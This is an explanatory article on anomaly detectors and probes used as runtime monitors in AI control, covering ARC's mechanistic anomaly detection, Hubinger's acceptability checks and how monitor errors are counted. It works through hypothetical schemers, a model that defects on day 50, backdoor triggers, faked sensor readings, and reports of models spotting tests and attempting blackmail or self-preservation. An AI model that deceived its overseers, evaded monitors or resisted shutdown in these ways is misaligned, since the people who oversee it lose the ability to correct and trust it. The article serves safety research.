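# Anomaly detectors as runtime monitors in AI control protocols

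## What a runtime monitor is and how its errors are counted

An anomaly detector learns from normal examples, without any bad ones, and flags whatever differs from them. Banks use such detectors to catch credit card fraud, and network administrators use them to catch intruders. *Machine learning for Internet of Things data analysis* (2018) also lists ecosystem disturbances and military surveillance among their uses. In AI safety, an anomaly detector can serve as a runtime monitor, which scores a model's actions or internal states while the model is in use.

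*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts runtime monitors by type, including anomaly detectors, filters and event loggers. It also sorts them by what they watch, which can be a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal computation.

### Learning what is normal

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained anomaly detection to the podcast host Daniel Filan with the example of a factory that makes widgets. Nobody at the factory can say what a bad widget is, but everyone knows that the average widget is good. So the factory measures several properties of each widget. If a widget lies more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more of the measurements, the factory does not sell it. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of a measurement around its average.)

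The factory's scheme has a record of what is normal, a score, a threshold and a response to an alarm, as do detectors for AI models. The scheme can fail in two ways. The factory will throw out a sound widget with an unusual finish, and it will sell a cracked one if none of its measurements detects cracks.

A classifier, by contrast, learns a boundary between good and bad widgets from examples of both. This works when the bad cases resemble one another, but often they do not, and the classifier may miss kinds of fault that were absent from its training examples. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) describes normal data as a well-defined class and anomalies as a collection of unrelated examples that are hard to gather.

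Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the equivalent problem for an AI model. The detector's builders have the model and a trusted set of examples that they believe contain no bad behaviour. They may also have untrusted examples, but they do not know which of those are bad. If they did, Jenner notes, they could train a classifier with ordinary supervised learning. If a few bad cases have slipped into the trusted set, the detector learns to treat them as normal. The meta-survey warns of this kind of contamination in anomaly detection generally.

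### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next by putting the text it has received through many layers of arithmetic. Activations are the numbers it computes along the way. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls them the signature of a model's internal computations. A monitor can measure them in addition to the text the model writes and the commands it issues.

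A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers build one. They choose a concept and label a set of texts according to whether the concept is present. They run the texts through the model, record the activations, and fit the probe to predict the labels from those numbers. Often the probe is a single weighted sum:

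score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations at one place in the model, and the fitting process chooses the w's and b. The sum takes little extra compute, because the model has to compute the activations anyway, and it can be ready before a harmful action is complete. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives both points as reasons for the interest in probes. According to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the UK AISI summary, developers have started to use simple probes like this in some production systems.

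A probe can find only a concept that somebody has defined well enough to collect examples of, so it will not turn up anything unexpected. It also picks up correlations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the activations that track a concept in the dataset may not affect what the model does, and that with so many activations to choose from, some will match the labels by accident.

A probe therefore counts as a classifier, even though it reads the model's internals. A probe for sabotage needs examples of sabotage, and someone has to construct them if no real ones exist. An anomaly detector can read the same activations without any such examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the most ambitious version of this, flags a model's output when it arose for unusual internal reasons, even if the input and output look ordinary. It suits cases where the output doesn't show whether something is wrong.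 ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a camera feed that shows a diamond sitting safely in its vault after someone has tampered with the cameras. The approach's weak point is that nobody has a generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Jenner considers finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem.

### Defection and control protocols

A model that passes its tests before release may still do harm later, so developers have reason to keep monitoring it. In the interview with Filan, Xu discusses a system that checks the date every day and works as asked until day 50. Its developers train it up to day 40 and use it until day 60, so it behaves well throughout training and then acts against them on day 50. This is a defection, a deliberate harmful act by a model that had until then behaved as wanted. Jenner uses the older term "treacherous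 turn" for a model that performs well in training as a means to an end and acts against its developers once it is able to take over.

More tests of the same kind would not help much. A million trials without a defection are good evidence that the model defects at a rate not much above one in a million, as Xu says, if the conditions of use match those of the trials. But no trial took place on day 50, so the trials give the developers no evidence about that day.

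UK AISI reports that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Taylor and colleagues say that this is already threatening to undermine some audits. Casper and Mindermann add that in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, models have attempted blackmail and self-preservation. A model that can tell a test from real use has one of the abilities it would need to defect, but these findings don't establish whether it would be inclined to do so.

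Monitoring is also useful when an AI has no bad intent. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) keep information from one session to the next and take in material from outside. Casper and Mindermann's companion report on agents warns that an agent in operation may therefore no longer behave as it did when its developers approved it. The report calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account of itself.

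A control protocol is a set of rules for using a model safely on the assumption that it may be working against its operators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, describes control as the second of two lines of defence. The first is training, which aims to produce a model that does not pursue the wrong goals, and control is meant to limit the damage if training fails. Borrowing from computer security, the agenda treats the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has legitimate access and might abuse it. Operators restrict its access, log and audit its actions, and look for anomalies.

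In a simple protocol, the model proposes an action and the monitor scores it before it takes effect. If the score is below the threshold, the action goes ahead. If it is above, the operators' rules determine what happens next; UK AISI mentions blocking the action, rolling it back, or having the model produce a fresh one. A monitor whose alarm triggers a set response is a tripwire. The DeepMind agenda proposes monitors in layers, where one that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one that uses more.

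Monitors make mistakes, and a capable model may be able to evade them. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions and adding control measures would be enough to prevent harm. The answer affects how far developers can rely on safeguards while a model is in use, and how much evidence they need beforehand that the model is aligned.

### Counting errors

Suppose that a monitor scores 1,000 actions, of which 20 are in fact bad. The numbers are invented.

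| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad (20 in 1,000, or 2%). The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags (16 in 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (49 in 980, or 5%).

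Only 16 of the 65 alarms are right, about one in four, even with a false-positive rate of 5%, because harmless cases outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. With a lower base rate, the proportion of right alarms would be smaller. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide than the false-positive rate. This monitor sorts 947 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would sort 980 correctly.

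All of these counts, apart from the base rate, depend on the threshold. A higher one reduces the false alarms and lets more bad cases through; a lower one does the opposite. Researchers who want to compare monitors without settling on a threshold usually report the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

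AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of the bad case and S⁻ is the score of the harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 20 bad and 980 harmless cases in the table make 19,600 possible pairs. If there are no ties, an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the bad case has the higher score in 17,640 of those pairs.

An operator deploys a score and a threshold, along with a rule for combining scores when one task produces several. As Gao remarks, the operator does not deploy an AUROC. A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at the threshold its operator has to use. Suppose that 60 of the 980 harmless cases score higher than every bad case, and the other 920 score lower than every bad case. The AUROC is then 920/980, or 0.94. But an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 5% has to set the threshold so that it flags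 at most 49 harmless cases. The 49 highest scores all belong to those 60 harmless cases, so the monitor catches none of the bad cases.

In an experiment by Gao, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, read tool results that contained planted malicious instructions. A monitor on the agent's activations had to predict whether it would carry them out. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 bad cases at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate. The sample is small, just under the 40 bad cases Gao had set as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the result is better evidence that a monitor can combine a high AUROC with a low detection rate than of how often this happens. Gao's monitors did much better at their 5% settings on two other benchmarks. One with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of the bad cases, and one with an AUROC of 0.935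 caught 72%. The monitor with the higher AUROC therefore had the lower detection rate, although the tasks differ.

The rates also depend on what counts as one case. If a harmless task involves ten checks, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reviewer who investigates every task with an alarm would therefore investigate about 40% of such tasks. In Gao's experiment with the planted instructions, a case was a set of ten attempts at the same task, and the 5% applied to the whole set.

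### Accepting a model and letting an action through

Taylor and colleagues divide oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An anomaly detector can help with the first two, but its score is used to make a different decision in each.

Before deployment, the detector can serve as an acceptability check, a test that developers apply during training to decide whether to accept a whole model or a single training example. Developers usually have time to repeat the test or look at a flagged example by hand, and if they discard a harmless example by mistake, they lose only a little data. Accepting a model is more consequential because the decision covers everything the model does afterwards.

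A runtime monitor judges one action at a time, such as a command that an agent is about to run. Each action gets its own score, so allowing one doesn't commit the operators to allowing the next. But the monitor has to decide on every action, often with little time, and a false alarm delays work that somebody asked for. If the monitor misses a bad action, the action goes ahead.

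## The original proposal: accept a model if it acts for its normal reasons

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger set out a detailed plan for checking whether a model is acceptable. It came out of his research at OpenAI, done with guidance from Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. Hubinger proposed that an overseer inspect the model during training and penalise it for any sign that it might behave unacceptably once in use. The overseer therefore needs an acceptability predicate, a stated condition that the model either meets or fails.

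### A condition for the overseer to check

Hubinger took his idea of acceptability from Christiano, who set two requirements for it. Developers should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. For example, a coding model that accidentally writes a buggy program has behaved acceptably, but one that deliberately hides a security hole has not, even if the program runs well.

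The overseer still needs a specific condition that achieves this. Hubinger's suggestions included corrigibility (the model accepts correction), non-deception and myopia (roughly, the model cares only about its immediate task).

He thought developers should reward acceptable behaviour along with good performance, but that this might not be enough. Such training gives a guarantee only about average behaviour, and the guarantee no longer holds when the conditions of use differ from those of training. The model may also have learned a different objective from the one its developers rewarded. If it is deceptive, it will behave acceptably for as long as it believes it is in training.

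Adversarial training is a stronger method. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developers penalise the model for each one. But nobody can construct every input in advance. Hubinger gives Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to find the factors itself. Such a model would pass every test and could still misbehave once somebody published the factors.

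Hubinger's "relaxed" version lets the adversary describe an input without producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is enough. The overseer, who might be a person with the model's help, then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

risk = Pr(an input in deployment fits the description) × Pr(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it does)

The model's penalty depends on the largest risk the adversary can find. If the overseer puts the chance of the factors turning up at 10% and the chance that the model would then misbehave at 50%, the risk is 5%. The overseer can't run the model on the factors, so it has to estimate the 50% from an understanding of how the model works. Hubinger concluded that the approach depended entirely on transparency, meaning the overseer's ability to see inside the model.

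Even with good transparency tools, the condition the overseer should check for is hard to specify. It must be clear enough to apply to actions nobody has seen yet, and it must cover what the model might become. Hubinger describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or knew more about its situation. An overseer who looked only for present deception would accept this model. A very strict condition would avoid this problem but might rule out every useful model. Hubinger considered it most critical that developers can find, without too much difficulty, a competitive model that the overseer can verify is acceptable.

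Hubinger also calculated how far a record of good behaviour could stand in for such a condition. In his simple case, a model has some fixed chance of behaving unacceptably at each step, and the overseer begins by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. If the model has behaved acceptably for m steps of training, the probability that it behaves unacceptably at least once in n steps of deployment is

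n / (m + n + 1)

After a million good steps, the formula gives about 0.1% for a deployment of 1,000 steps and about 50% for one of a million. The formula, like Xu's point about a million trials, holds only if deployment matches training, and Hubinger doubted that developers could guarantee this.

### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano's alternative grew out of a problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking results. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may well have information that would reveal the tampering, but people who see only its predicted images can't tell that it would happen.

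In a November 2022 post written by Christiano about joint work with Mark Xu, ARC proposed a way to tell these cases apart without defining what it means for the diamond to be safe. The method starts with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does.

The next step is to explain why the model predicts what it does on this set. Its predictions have a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree with one another, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. The model predicts this because its developers trained it to match reality, but that explanation doesn't help with a new input. Christiano wanted a mechanistic explanation, which would start from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the kinds of input it receives, and show how the computation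 produces the pattern. He did not ask for a proof, which he thought would be infeasible for a complex model.

When a new input arrives and the model again predicts that the diamond will appear safe, the detector tests whether the same explanation still applies. Suppose the explanation is roughly that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture does not change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the frames now match only because the robber made an object that reflects light in the same way. Christiano thought that even a replica perfect to the last atom would fail the test. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, whereas the swap is a very large disturbance that happens to leave everything looking the same.

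ARC's formal statement starts with a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. E[f] is the average of f over the trusted set, and x* is the new input. The detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that normally make f vary. Suppose that f averages 0.70 on the trusted set and is 0.95 on the new input, so the difference is 0.25. If the usual reasons account for 0.24 of this, there is almost nothing left to explain. If they account for only 0.05, something new has produced the other 0.20, and the detector should flag the case.

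An unfamiliar input can pass this test if the model handles it in the usual way. Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than ever before. It adds them by the same procedure, so the detector should not flag the input.

Developers who use this test don't have to write down a condition such as non-deception, but they still need a clean trusted set and an adequate definition of an explanation. ARC did not yet have such a definition. It was working on heuristic arguments, which estimate how a computation will behave by treating its parts as independent unless there is a reason not to. Christiano also mentioned causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research for testing proposed explanations of a network's behaviour.

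### How common a reason has to be

In practice there will be many reasons why the diamond appears safe. Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any of the trusted examples, there may have been a small chance of tampering, so the best explanation of the model's behaviour may include tampering. The detector has no labels marking which reasons are bad.

Christiano's answer was to put a limit on how common the bad reasons can be. In the simplest case there are N separate reasons, and reason k produces the effect with probability pₖ. The developers prepare the trusted set carefully enough to believe that bad reasons make up no more than a small share ε of the total. A set S of reasons is then "plausibly good" if

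Σₖ∈S pₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

For a new input, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the effect. If that set doesn't explain the effect, the detector treats the input as abnormal, even if other sets do explain it.

Suppose that the diamond appears safe for four reasons, with invented shares:

| Reason | Share | Share of the other three | Flagged if ε = 1% | Flagged if ε = 10% |
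|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 60% | 40% | No | No |
| The lock stops the thief | 30% | 70% | No | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.5% | 90.5% | No | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes | Yes |

With ε at 1%, a plausibly good set has to cover at least 99% of the total. It can leave out only tampering, because the other three reasons add up to 99.5%, so the detector flags only tampering. With ε at 10%, a set needs to cover only 90%, so it can also leave out the guard. The detector would then flag the guard's work along with the tampering, and about 9.5% of harmless cases would set off a false alarm. If the developers chose 0.1%, no set could leave out tampering, and the detector would miss it.

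When the reasons are separate like this, the rule amounts to flagging any reason whose share of the total is ε or less. In the example, any ε from 0.5% up to just under 9.5% gives the right result, but the developers would have to choose it without seeing the labels in the left-hand column. They also need the harmless reasons to be more common than the bad ones, which nothing guarantees.

A case can also have mixed causes. If the lock accounts for 70% of the effect on some input and tampering for 30%, then at ε = 1% the least a plausibly good set can explain is 70%. The developers then have to decide whether 70% is enough.

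The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides things up. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay where they are). Each kind's share equals ε, so a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them, and the rule cannot distinguish the omitted kind from tampering. He considered such false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could choose a smaller ε, or have the AI propose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did in training.

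He was more worried about how the sets are put together. Each reason should be like a term in a sum, which a set either includes or leaves out whole. If sets could be chosen case by case, somebody could build one that covered every case except the new one. That set would nearly always be plausibly good, so the detector would flag everything.

In Filan (2023), Xu described a version of the rule that uses two sensors, a camera and a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is there half the time, so each sensor reports it half the time. Both report it together in 50% of cases, because the diamond sets off both, whereas independent sensors would do so in only 25%. Any explanation that covers 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour in training has to include this common cause. It can leave out the rare coincidence in which separate faults set off both sensors at once. If an AI later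 manipulates each sensor separately, the detector can find an explanation that was good enough for training but doesn't account for the sensors' agreement.

The same strictness can also lead the detector to flag useful actions because they are new. Christiano acknowledged that it might flag a clever new defence of the diamond as readily as tampering. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum replied that the important cases are typically those where people want things done for unusual reasons.

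### Training and deployment uses

Christiano's test works like a runtime monitor, because it judges one output at a time, before anyone acts on it. In the diamond example, the developers use the model to choose a plan, and they reject any plan that might make the diamond appear safe for an abnormal reason. Hubinger's predicate is a training tool that an overseer applies to a whole model before anyone uses it, so using it as a runtime monitor would repurpose it.

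In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano also imagines a defection by a model that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. In training it predicts accurately because it has worked out that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both kinds of behaviour use the same parts of the model. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In deployment, its answers vary with its strategy, and the detector might be able to pick up this difference.

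If it did, Christiano wrote, the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the input that had set off the alarm. The 2022 proposal therefore already included a tripwire. He saw that this might not work in some high-stakes situations, because a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or the developers might have no reliable way to judge the flagged case and so could not retrain the model on it. Xu described much the same procedure to Filan in 2023, although he called the question of what happens after an alarm "a bit confusing".

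The post also gives a reason to run detectors during deployment rather than before it. Christiano suggested testing detectors on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained the model to respond to. A detector could either recognise a triggering input when it arrives or examine a model at rest to determine whether it has a backdoor at all. He expected the first task to be radically easier because the detector has access to the attack itself. A runtime monitor has this advantage, whereas an overseer who must accept or reject a model before use has to anticipate the trigger, which could be as hard to find as the factors of RSA-2048.

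Later work put more emphasis on the training use. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) were concerned that a model may respond to cues its supervisors don't know about. For instance, a model might learn that flattery sways the people who rate its answers, and their ratings would then reinforce the flattery. They proposed using a detector to flag suspect training signals so that developers could investigate or discard them.

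Johnston and colleagues also had deployment in mind, and tested their detectors in two settings. In the "offline" setting, the detector learns from trusted examples and from unlabelled examples of the kind it will have to judge. This resembles a situation where developers can tolerate some failures and improve the detector as they collect more cases. In the "online" setting, the detector learns only from the trusted examples. They compared this to the harder problem of catching bad behaviour the first time it occurs in deployment. Results were uneven in both settings.

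So researchers had both uses in mind for most of this history. The larger change came between 2019 and 2022, when they moved from judging a whole model to judging a single output.

### ARC's position in 2026

In an overview from October 2024, ARC called mechanistic anomaly detection its most promising approach to telling a model's mechanisms apart. By 2026 the method was no longer a priority. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself, listed five ingredients of ARC's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, with mechanistic anomaly detection last and labelled "optional".

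Winer still thinks the approach would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (a model's exploitation of flaws in how developers score it) if anyone got it to work. But he writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the approach is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models perform well.

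The main plan is to estimate from a model's internals how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then to train it until the estimate is low enough. The estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, because a deceptive model would exploit that assumption. ARC also intends to follow the model throughout training and record each new structure as it forms. Winer's reason for this comes from cryptography, where most researchers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled in this way, inspecting them after training would be too late.

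This plan is closer to Hubinger's than to the diamond test. It produces an estimate for a whole model during training, and someone has to define what the model should and shouldn't do. Winer lists that definition as a separate ingredient and considers it the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The technical side is also at an early stage. ARC has a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does, but its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights. Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure that training adds.

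Christiano has since come back to lead the organisation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how models behave in training, use them to predict how the models will behave elsewhere, and build a better training objective from those predictions. He still believes that explanations could help developers define objectives in terms of why a regularity holds, which is the intuition behind the diamond example. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because the main obstacle is probably finding explanations at all. He puts the chance that finding them will prove tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

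## What has to be defined when the detector moves to deployment

Developers who want an anomaly detector to catch misbehaviour must define what behaviour is acceptable, supply a trusted set, and decide when two actions have "the same reason".

Hubinger's overseer needed a written standard of acceptability because it had to judge a whole model before anyone used it. A runtime alarm lets developers postpone much of that work until a case arises and a reviewer can look at what the model did. Developers still need a trusted set, and it has to be larger because it must cover the variety of real use. If the detector compares reasons, someone must also define what counts as the same reason on an input nobody has seen before, which Hubinger's overseer did not require.

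### Leaving "bad" to the reviewer

In the simplest arrangement, which Xu described to Filan, the developers list the mechanisms that occurred in training, and the detector flags everything else. People inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to the list if it turns out to be harmless. Reviewers have to recognise a defection when they see one, but nobody has to describe it in advance.

In 2022 ARC thought this might be good enough for catching a deceptive model. It was not good enough for the diamond problem, where people can look at the result without seeing that anything is wrong. Xu gave an extreme example in which an AI kills nearly everyone and fakes the readings of every camera and heartbeat sensor. A lone survivor with access to all those sensors could not tell whether anyone else was alive. A reviewer in that position knows what "bad" means but cannot tell whether the outcome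 is bad.

Jenner's example of a company staffed entirely by AIs is less extreme. The owner wants the company to make money legally and sends in an auditor from time to time. The developers train the AI to predict what the auditor will conclude. They also collect cases in which they watched the company closely enough to be sure it did not deceive the auditor. The detector then checks whether each favourable prediction arises for the same reasons as in those cases. If one doesn't, the owner pays for a much more thorough audit than usual.

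The scheme works if a thorough audit finds the truth. Some of the company's dealings may be too complicated for that. Jenner suggests that the developers might then have to treat anything suspicious as malign, which would mean defining "bad" after all, as "unusual".

Reviewers may be in this position more often as models improve. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even optimists about monitoring and control typically expect these methods to break down eventually, when people who have only untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI.

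### A trusted set for real use

During training, developers choose the tasks, so they can draw the trusted set from the same source as the cases they want to judge. In deployment, users choose the tasks, so the trusted set and the new cases may come from different sources. Xu's argument for flagging everything new assumes that the sources match. If they do, a trusted set of a million cases probably contains any harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million cases, and the detector won't flag it. Xu told Filan that the false-positive rate should therefore be around one in a million, and that developers could lower it by collecting more data.

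This estimate works for a single rare mechanism, but real use may involve a great many. If each harmless case involves one mechanism, and mechanism k occurs with probability pₖ, the expected false-positive rate after m trusted cases is

Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᵐ

Each term is the chance that a new case involves mechanism k, multiplied by the chance that the trusted set missed it. A mechanism that occurs once in a million cases adds about 0.37 false alarms per million. Ten thousand mechanisms that rare would add about 3,700. Ten million trusted cases would bring the total below one per million, so Xu's remedy works if the mix of cases stays the same while the developers collect them.

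Variety can also make detection itself harder. Researchers at EleutherAI tested detectors on language models that behave differently depending on whether a prompt mentions Alice or Bob. When they replaced each name with a group of names and kept some names back for the test, the extra names made detection harder.

The trusted set also has to be free of misbehaviour, which is difficult when it also has to be varied. David Matolcsi, who wrote a critique of ARC's plans after working there, thinks it is probably impossible for a set to meet both requirements. A set that represents real use will include complicated tasks, where people are most likely to overlook misbehaviour.

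A trusted set with no harmful acts may still contain the behaviour of a schemer, a model that behaves well for now because it expects to gain power by doing so. If the model was scheming throughout training, it produced every trusted example while scheming. Jenner accepts that this could happen. His detector would look for the moment when the model acts on its scheme, so the trusted examples need only be free of bad acts, even if the model's motives were bad throughout. He finds this scary, and says that developers would need to be highly confident in the method to rely on such a detector as their only defence.

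In the interview with Filan, Xu asked how anyone would know that the clean set was clean. He suggested starting with a model whose weights are still random. Such a model can't do anything coherent, let alone hack every sensor, so if the diamond appears on camera, it is really there. The developers could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a later, more sophisticated version of the model. Xu said he didn't quite know how this would work. The proposal is also somewhat circular, because the developers would need a test for "the same reason" to certify the examples from which the detector learns the usual reasons.

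### A date check that changes its answer

Filan used the example of a system that turns against its developers on day 50 to question whether a defection must involve a new mechanism. The system has had the plan from the beginning and checks the date every day, so on day 50 it runs the same mechanism as before and only the date is different.

Xu replied that the answer depends on what an explanation of the system's good behaviour has to contain. Anyone who examines the system will find that it checks the date and that one result of the check leads to murder. The explanation of why it never murdered anyone in training therefore has to include the fact that the day was always earlier than 50. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the explanation fails, and the detector can raise an alarm without having to predict what the system is about to do.

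Hilton (2025) used a similar example in *Low probability estimation*: a deceptive model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Xu's rule would cover this model too, since the rule flags anything that was effectively constant in training and differs in deployment.

The rule also flags harmless changes, as Xu acknowledged. For example, a model trained before 2024 will eventually see a 2024 date for the first time. Filan added that a new date isn't always trivial. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023, which it had not been told in training. A detector has to take dates into account to catch the day-50 system, so it will raise some false alarms whenever the year changes.

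### An honest defence that nobody has seen before

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, but in deployment a robber tries and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. ARC's 2022 post distinguishes three reasons the diamond might appear safe: nobody tried to steal it, the AI stopped a thief, or someone tampered with the sensors. Christiano thought the detector could probably distinguish a defence from tampering. But it might also distinguish a defence from the ordinary case in which nobody tries anything, and then it would flag the defence as anomalous, just as it would flag tampering. A commenter on ARC's post gave a safe cure for cancer as an example of what people will want from AI, and nothing in a trusted set would resemble that.

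In Matolcsi's example, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could define "the usual reason" for the diamond staying there so that it includes this defence and still excludes tampering.

Matolcsi's former colleagues agreed that events like this would set off false alarms, but most expected such events to be rare. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a somewhat unfamiliar drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had a working algorithm or any idea what one would look like.

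Xu answers that a new situation need not involve new reasoning. Every input differs from everything in the training data, yet models usually cope, presumably because what they have learned applies to many cases. He and Filan discussed an AI journalist that has to report on an attempted coup in Russia, an event unlike any in its training. The detector should not flag the AI for describing what its cameras show and filing the story, since that is its usual job. But if the AI starts to make things up, or hides the coup out of loyalty to Russia, the detector should flag it because it has switched to a different way of working.

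Filan then changed the AI's job from journalist to commander of the Russian army. The AI now has to work out what to do about a mutiny, a problem it has never thought about. It may still be applying very general principles of reasoning. But if "the same reasoning" is defined that broadly, it also covers a model that always waits until it can take over and then does so.

Xu called this "an extremely valid objection" and restated it using the example of a meteor about to hit the Earth. People will want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect the meteor, but not to start a rebellion while everyone is distracted. The detector has to allow the first unprecedented plan and stop the second. Xu responded by comparing fewer things, which led to the two-sensor proposal.

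### A schemer that defects for its usual reason

A schemer always does whatever will bring it the most power in the long run, which may mean being helpful for years before one day betraying its developers. Matolcsi argues that the reason is the same in both cases, so the detector won't flag the betrayal if developers define reasons broadly. If they define reasons narrowly, the detector may catch it, but it will also flag many harmless actions in new situations. There may be a definition that avoids both problems, but he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

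Jenner raised the same concern about his own proposal and answered it. "The AI is pursuing its goals" is true of everything a schemer does, so it doesn't explain any particular output. A good explanation also has to include why the AI thinks this output will serve its goals. During an attempted takeover, it would have to include the AI's belief that it can now succeed, a belief the AI never had in training. The schemer then resembles the day-50 system, with a belief about its chances of success in place of the date.

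Xu said something similar when Filan suggested that an AI's wish for an outcome might explain why the outcome occurred. He replied that mechanisms have to be more detailed than that, because wanting something does not make it happen. The explanation has to include how the particular action caused the outcome.

Jenner's answer works best against a model that does nothing wrong until it gets one major opportunity. Matolcsi points out that a schemer may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training. An explanation of its behaviour in training would then have to include its occasional belief that it could get away with something. A later betrayal would be larger, but not entirely new. ARC's ε rule could still catch the betrayal if the earlier acts made up less than ε of the behaviour in the trusted set, but developers can't measure the share of acts they haven't noticed.

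### Whether anything new may pass

Jenner distinguishes two versions of the problem. In "in-distribution" anomaly detection, the developers are willing to flag every out-of-distribution input, meaning any input unlike the cases in the trusted set. In "off-distribution" detection, they want the detector to treat some of these inputs as normal.

The in-distribution version is already useful against rare, high-stakes failures. If people can establish with enough effort that nobody tampered with anything, they may be able to build a trusted set broad enough to make flagging everything outside it practical. This would deal with the day-50 system and a schemer that waits for its chance.

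The nanobot and meteor examples belong to the off-distribution version, in which the detector has to learn from easy cases that people can check and then judge harder ones correctly. Jenner thinks this requires something more, such as a better understanding of the model's internals or a way to control how the detector generalises. He is far from confident that the approaches he knows of will work.

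Xu made much the same division in the interview with Filan. In his in-distribution world, things don't change too fast, the AI doesn't need to take actions that people don't understand, and reviewers can take their time over each alarm. He thought that solving only this version would help with deceptive alignment, or perhaps with some forms of it. But he also thought that most likely nothing would work, and that if one version was solved, both probably would be.

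Operators who review every alarm can manage with the in-distribution version if they accept that it will flag unfamiliar but useful actions. If they want the AI to act on new ideas without waiting for a reviewer, they need the off-distribution version. ARC has considered defining an anomaly more precisely by using either a slower model that developers already trust or the agreement between two sensors.

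### Safe distillation

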